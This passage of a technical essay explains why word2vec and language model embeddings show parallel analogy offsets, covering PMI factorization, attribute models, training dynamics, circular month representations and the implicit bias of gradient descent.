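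In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that the skip-gram version of word2vec reaches its lowest possible loss when its word vectors r(x) and context vectors s(y) satisfy

r(x)·s(y) = PMI(x, y) − log k

where k is the number of random words that training draws for each real neighbour.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, used this equation to prove a conjecture from the original GloVe paper. The offset from "king" to "queen" equals the offset from "man" to "woman" exactly when, for every word w,

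p(w|king) / p(w|queen) = p(w|man) / p(w|woman)

The logarithm of the left side is PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen), which equals s(w)·(r(king) − r(queen)). The right side works the same way. If the context vectors span the space, the rest of the argument is the same as for Lemma 8 with β = 1.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the squared distance between the vectors for words x and y decreases linearly as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) increases. All the pairs in a perfect analogy must therefore have the same sum. The proof assumes that each context vector is a fixed multiple of the same word's word vector. This assumption determines the basis up to rotation.

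Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the second theorem on 14 relations. Relations whose sum varied more among their pairs tended to score lower on the analogy test, with a correlation of −0.70. Well-known capitals scored 95% and currencies 9%. But a typical country and its capital appeared together about 3,400 times in the text, and a typical country and its currency only 19 times, so noisy counts could explain much of that gap.

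### Why should the ratios match?

The ratio condition restates the question about vectors as one about text. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed an answer in 2016. In their model, a topic vector drifts around a sphere as the text goes on, and a word is more likely to appear when its vector points in a similar direction to the topic vector. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of any two approximates the PMI of their words.

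*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) objects that an even spread would make all the important eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, but the real ones vary widely. (An eigenvector of the table is a pattern across words, and its eigenvalue measures the pattern's strength.) The 2016 theory also takes the matching ratios as given and mainly explains why noise doesn't spoil them.

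In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales based their explanation on paraphrase. Roughly, if "king" and "woman" together predict the same neighbouring words as "queen" and "man" together, the two sums of vectors should be equal, apart from error terms that the paper spells out. Louis Fournier and Ewan Dunbar replied in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that the paraphrases this argument needs don't hold in real text. The equation explains analogies only if the error terms are small, because any equation can be made true by adding large enough error terms.

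Korchinski and colleagues instead describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute multiplies the chance of two words appearing together by its own factor, independently of the others. Suppose that sharing a gender multiplies it by 1.5 and differing in gender by 0.5, while the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. The first four rows of this table show how often each pair appears together, as a multiple of chance:

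| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| queen ÷ king | ⅓ | 3 | ⅓ | 3 |
| woman ÷ man | ⅓ | 3 | ⅓ | 3 |
| queen − king | −1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| woman − man | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1.8 |

The ratios match because the factor for royalty cancels. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so vectors that reproduce the PMI have exactly equal offsets. Vectors that reproduce the table itself don't have equal offsets, because the table's differences aren't proportional. With m attributes there are 2^m possible words, but the PMI table has a rank of at most m + 1, so m + 1 dimensions are enough to reproduce it.

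This model also builds in the matching ratios, by assuming that attributes act independently. But it makes other predictions that don't obviously follow from that assumption. It predicts that analogies should work better with logarithms than with raw ratios, and they did in a table of 10,000 words from Wikipedia. It also predicts that analogies should still work when most words are missing. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they worked very well even after the researchers kept only 15% of the possible words and added noise.

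The model also explains the surprising earlier finding that "king" and "queen" still fit the pattern after researchers delete every sentence containing both. Each word's vector depends on how often the word appears near each of thousands of others, and the deletion changes only one of those counts. Removing the counts of related words appearing together from the Wikipedia table barely lowered the scores. The model doesn't cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that apply only to some words.

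### What word2vec learns first

The PMI equation holds exactly only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the rank of the PMI table, which never happens in practice. So we also need to know which approximation training finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied this with 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words. They simplified word2vec by replacing its loss with a polynomial approximation, choosing convenient weights for the word pairs and giving each word only one vector. They proved that the simplified model approximates a different table:

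M*(x, y) = (p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)) / ½(p(x, y) + p(x)p(y))

M* is close to the PMI for words that meet about as often as chance predicts. For words that never meet, M* is −2 but the PMI is minus infinity. A least-squares fit to the PMI therefore wastes most of its effort on rare combinations, as the analogy scores show:

| Vectors | Analogy score |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% |
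| Best fit to M* | 66.3% |
| Best fit to the PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Best fit to the PMI | 8.4% |

Korchinski and colleagues avoided this problem in their Wikipedia test by adding 0.01 to every ratio before taking logarithms.

If the simplified model starts from very small random vectors, it learns the eigenvectors of M* one at a time, strongest first. On Wikipedia, the strongest ones correspond to broad topics such as biography and government. A relation such as the one between "went" and "going" depends mostly on a few strong eigenvectors, several of which relate to history or change over time. The offsets for such a relation look like one shared vector plus random noise. As training continues, weaker eigenvectors first add to the shared vector and later add mostly noise. This fits the evidence that real offsets are much more parallel than chance but still far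 from exactly parallel.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to language models and also finds that concepts emerge as the main components of the training statistics. Its simplified model learned all the components at once under one weighting of the loss, so a model need not learn the strongest components first.

### Regular relations that aren't parallel

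Some regular patterns in text produce curves instead of parallel offsets. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle along the two main directions of their vectors, and found similar circles in large language models.

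On such a circle, moving forward one month is always a turn of 30 degrees. The step from January to February is therefore perpendicular to the step from April to May, and opposite to the step from July to August. "The next month" is as regular a relation as "the female counterpart", but its offsets aren't parallel. Parallel offsets come from features that can be present or absent in a word independently of its other features, and a month's position in the calendar isn't that kind of feature.

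The circle also remained at moderate dimensions when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory from cycles to other kinds of symmetry.

### Hidden concepts in language models

A language model predicts tokens from whole contexts, so explaining its parallel vectors requires a different theory. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Yibo Jiang, Goutham Rajendran and colleagues, assumes that every token stands for its own combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

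Their first theorem, from the earlier section on parallel vectors, shows that the gender offsets are parallel within a subspace if the log-odds depend only on gender. It uses only contexts that leave gender open, and it requires the log-odds of the female word over the male one to be the same in all of them. If the two genders are equally common, these log-odds are all zero, so the offsets have zero projections onto the subspace and are only trivially parallel.

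Jiang and colleagues say the requirement holds when the concepts are independent. But after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the words "man" and "woman" both have a true probability of zero in their model, so the data don't determine the ratio between them.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with more than two values and any pattern of dependence between them. They also don't require the text to reveal every concept. Their result is easiest to see when each token y can come from only one combination of concepts, c. Then

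log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the context. The log-odds of two tokens are therefore a constant plus the difference between the log-probabilities of their combinations. If the unembedding offsets span the space, we can solve for the embedding, as in the proof of linear equivalence:

f(x) = A ℓ(x) + b

Here ℓ(x) lists log p(c|x) for every combination of concepts, and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts.

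Parallel offsets follow with one more assumption, that the concepts are independent once we know the context. If two contexts x₀ and x₁ differ only in one yes-or-no concept, all the other terms cancel, which leaves

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = (change in the log-odds of the concept) × a

where the vector a depends only on the concept. These are offsets between contexts, so the theorem says nothing directly about whether the unembedding offsets for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman" are parallel.

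The theorem also has an approximate version for tokens that don't fully reveal their concepts. It requires a set of tokens that spans the space, and any two tokens in the set must imply almost the same probabilities for every combination of concepts. "King" and "queen" couldn't both be in the set, because they imply different genders. This requirement makes the approximate version hard to apply to a real vocabulary.

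In simulations, linear classifiers recovered the hidden concepts more accurately when the text contained more information about them, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues also tested Park and colleagues' 27 relations in Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, comparing each relation's offset with the weights of a linear classifier for every relation. The dot products were close to 1 for matching relations and close to 0 for others. These dot products are weak evidence for the theory, because the weights of a classifier that separates two groups of vectors tend to point from one group to the other in any model, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

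### How gradient descent can align offsets

When a context rules out a word, as in the earlier "Once upon a" example, no finite value of that word's log-odds is best. Many different sets of vectors can then bring the loss as close to its minimum as we like, and the training method influences which set we get. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) studies this influence, called implicit bias because it comes from the training objective and algorithm rather than an explicit penalty.

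Jiang and colleagues prove that this bias can make offsets parallel. Here is a small version of their argument. One context, with the embedding (1, 1), allows only female words. Another, with the embedding (1, −1), allows only male words. Let (a, b) be the offset from a male word to its female counterpart. The log-odds of the female word are a + b in the first context, where they should be large and positive, and a − b in the second, where they should be large and negative. The simplified loss for this pair is

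exp(−(a + b)) + exp(a − b)

If we keep the embeddings fixed, small steps of gradient descent always increase b and always move a towards zero. Every offset therefore turns towards (0, 1), wherever it starts. The table follows two pairs of words whose offsets start out pointing in opposite directions:

| Offset of the first pair | Offset of the second pair | Cosine similarity | Loss for each pair |
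|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 3.09 |
| (0.42, 1) | (−0.42, 1) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| (0.06, 3) | (−0.06, 3) | 0.999 | 0.10 |

Gradient descent makes the log-odds proportional where the text doesn't determine them. Both coordinates affect the predictions here, so this is more than a selection among models with the same predictions.

A further theorem covers the case where the embeddings also change during training. If all the vectors start at right angles to one another and have equal lengths, the unembedding offsets for a concept end up parallel to the embedding offset for the same concept. A change of basis can destroy this alignment, so gradient descent favours some bases over others. This may be why the ordinary dot product worked better in Llama 2 than Park and colleagues expected.

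Both theorems cover only a small part of the training problem, with one concept and two contexts, so Jiang and colleagues also trained small models on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine similarity between offsets for the same concept was at least 0.97 for both unembeddings and embeddings. The concepts depended on each other in random ways, so matching log-odds in the data can't fully explain the high similarity. However, each model had only as many dimensions as concepts, which left little room for other arrangements of the vectors.

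In Llama 2, the average offset between embeddings of the same book passages in French and Spanish was more similar to the unembedding offset for French and Spanish words than to the offsets for unrelated concepts. The cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

### Why do plots show parallels?

Plots made with principal component analysis often show related word pairs as nearly parallel lines. Marconato and colleagues find this surprising because large components outside M and N would dominate such plots without affecting any prediction.

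These plots can make offsets look more parallel than they are. Suppose a relation's offsets have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.3, as inflections do in word2vec. Their shared part has a length of about 0.55, and the rest, if spread evenly over 300 dimensions, contributes only about 0.05 in each. In a plot of the shared direction and one other, a typical offset would point about 5 degrees from the shared direction, although the full angle between two offsets is about 73 degrees. Real plots are messier because principal component analysis chooses directions with more variance than average. Even so, a plot can show the shared direction only if nothing larger hides it, so the parallelism still needs explaining.

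Marconato and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the models meet the diversity condition, which rules out components outside M and N. The measured ranks support this for most of the models tested. But a change of basis could still make nearly parallel offsets look unrelated, so the diversity condition can't fully explain the plots.

Their other explanation is that the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the models with the same predictions over others. A short calculation, which isn't in their paper, supports this in a simple case. Suppose every context has its own freely adjustable embedding, as in the theory of Jiang and colleagues, and training uses very small steps of plain gradient descent. Then for each coordinate i, this quantity never changes:

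Σ fᵢ(x)² − Σ gᵢ(y)²

The first sum runs over all contexts and the second over all tokens. If a coordinate is f in one context's embedding and g in one token's unembedding, it contributes fg to the logit for that pair. If e is the rate at which the loss rises with that logit, gradient descent changes f at the rate −eg and g at the rate −ef. Both f² and g² then change at the rate −2efg, so f² − g² stays constant. Adding up all the contexts and tokens gives the result, which holds along any direction, not just the coordinate axes.

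If all the vectors start close to zero, the two sums stay almost equal. The unembeddings then can't have large components in a direction where the embeddings have none, and training can't stretch the unembeddings a hundredfold in some direction while shrinking the embeddings to match. In this simple case, gradient descent therefore prevents both changes that could hide a parallel. The simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues has a similar property by design. It uses only one vector per word, so the only changes of basis that preserve its dot products are rotations and reflections.

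Real language models are further from this case. A transformer computes its embeddings with shared weights and a final normalization, and its training usually adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Jiang and colleagues still got similar parallels in simulations with Adam, a popular training method that adjusts step sizes this way. But some real models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, have large components in directions with little direct effect on the output. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product didn't reflect meaning at all, so training doesn't always lead to coordinates in which related pairs look parallel.

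Training doesn't change the difference between the two sums, so large starting vectors can leave a large difference. An experiment could therefore compare models trained from small and large starting vectors. If small starting vectors are why parallels show up in plots, the models that start from larger ones should show them less clearly, even when their predictions are just as good.
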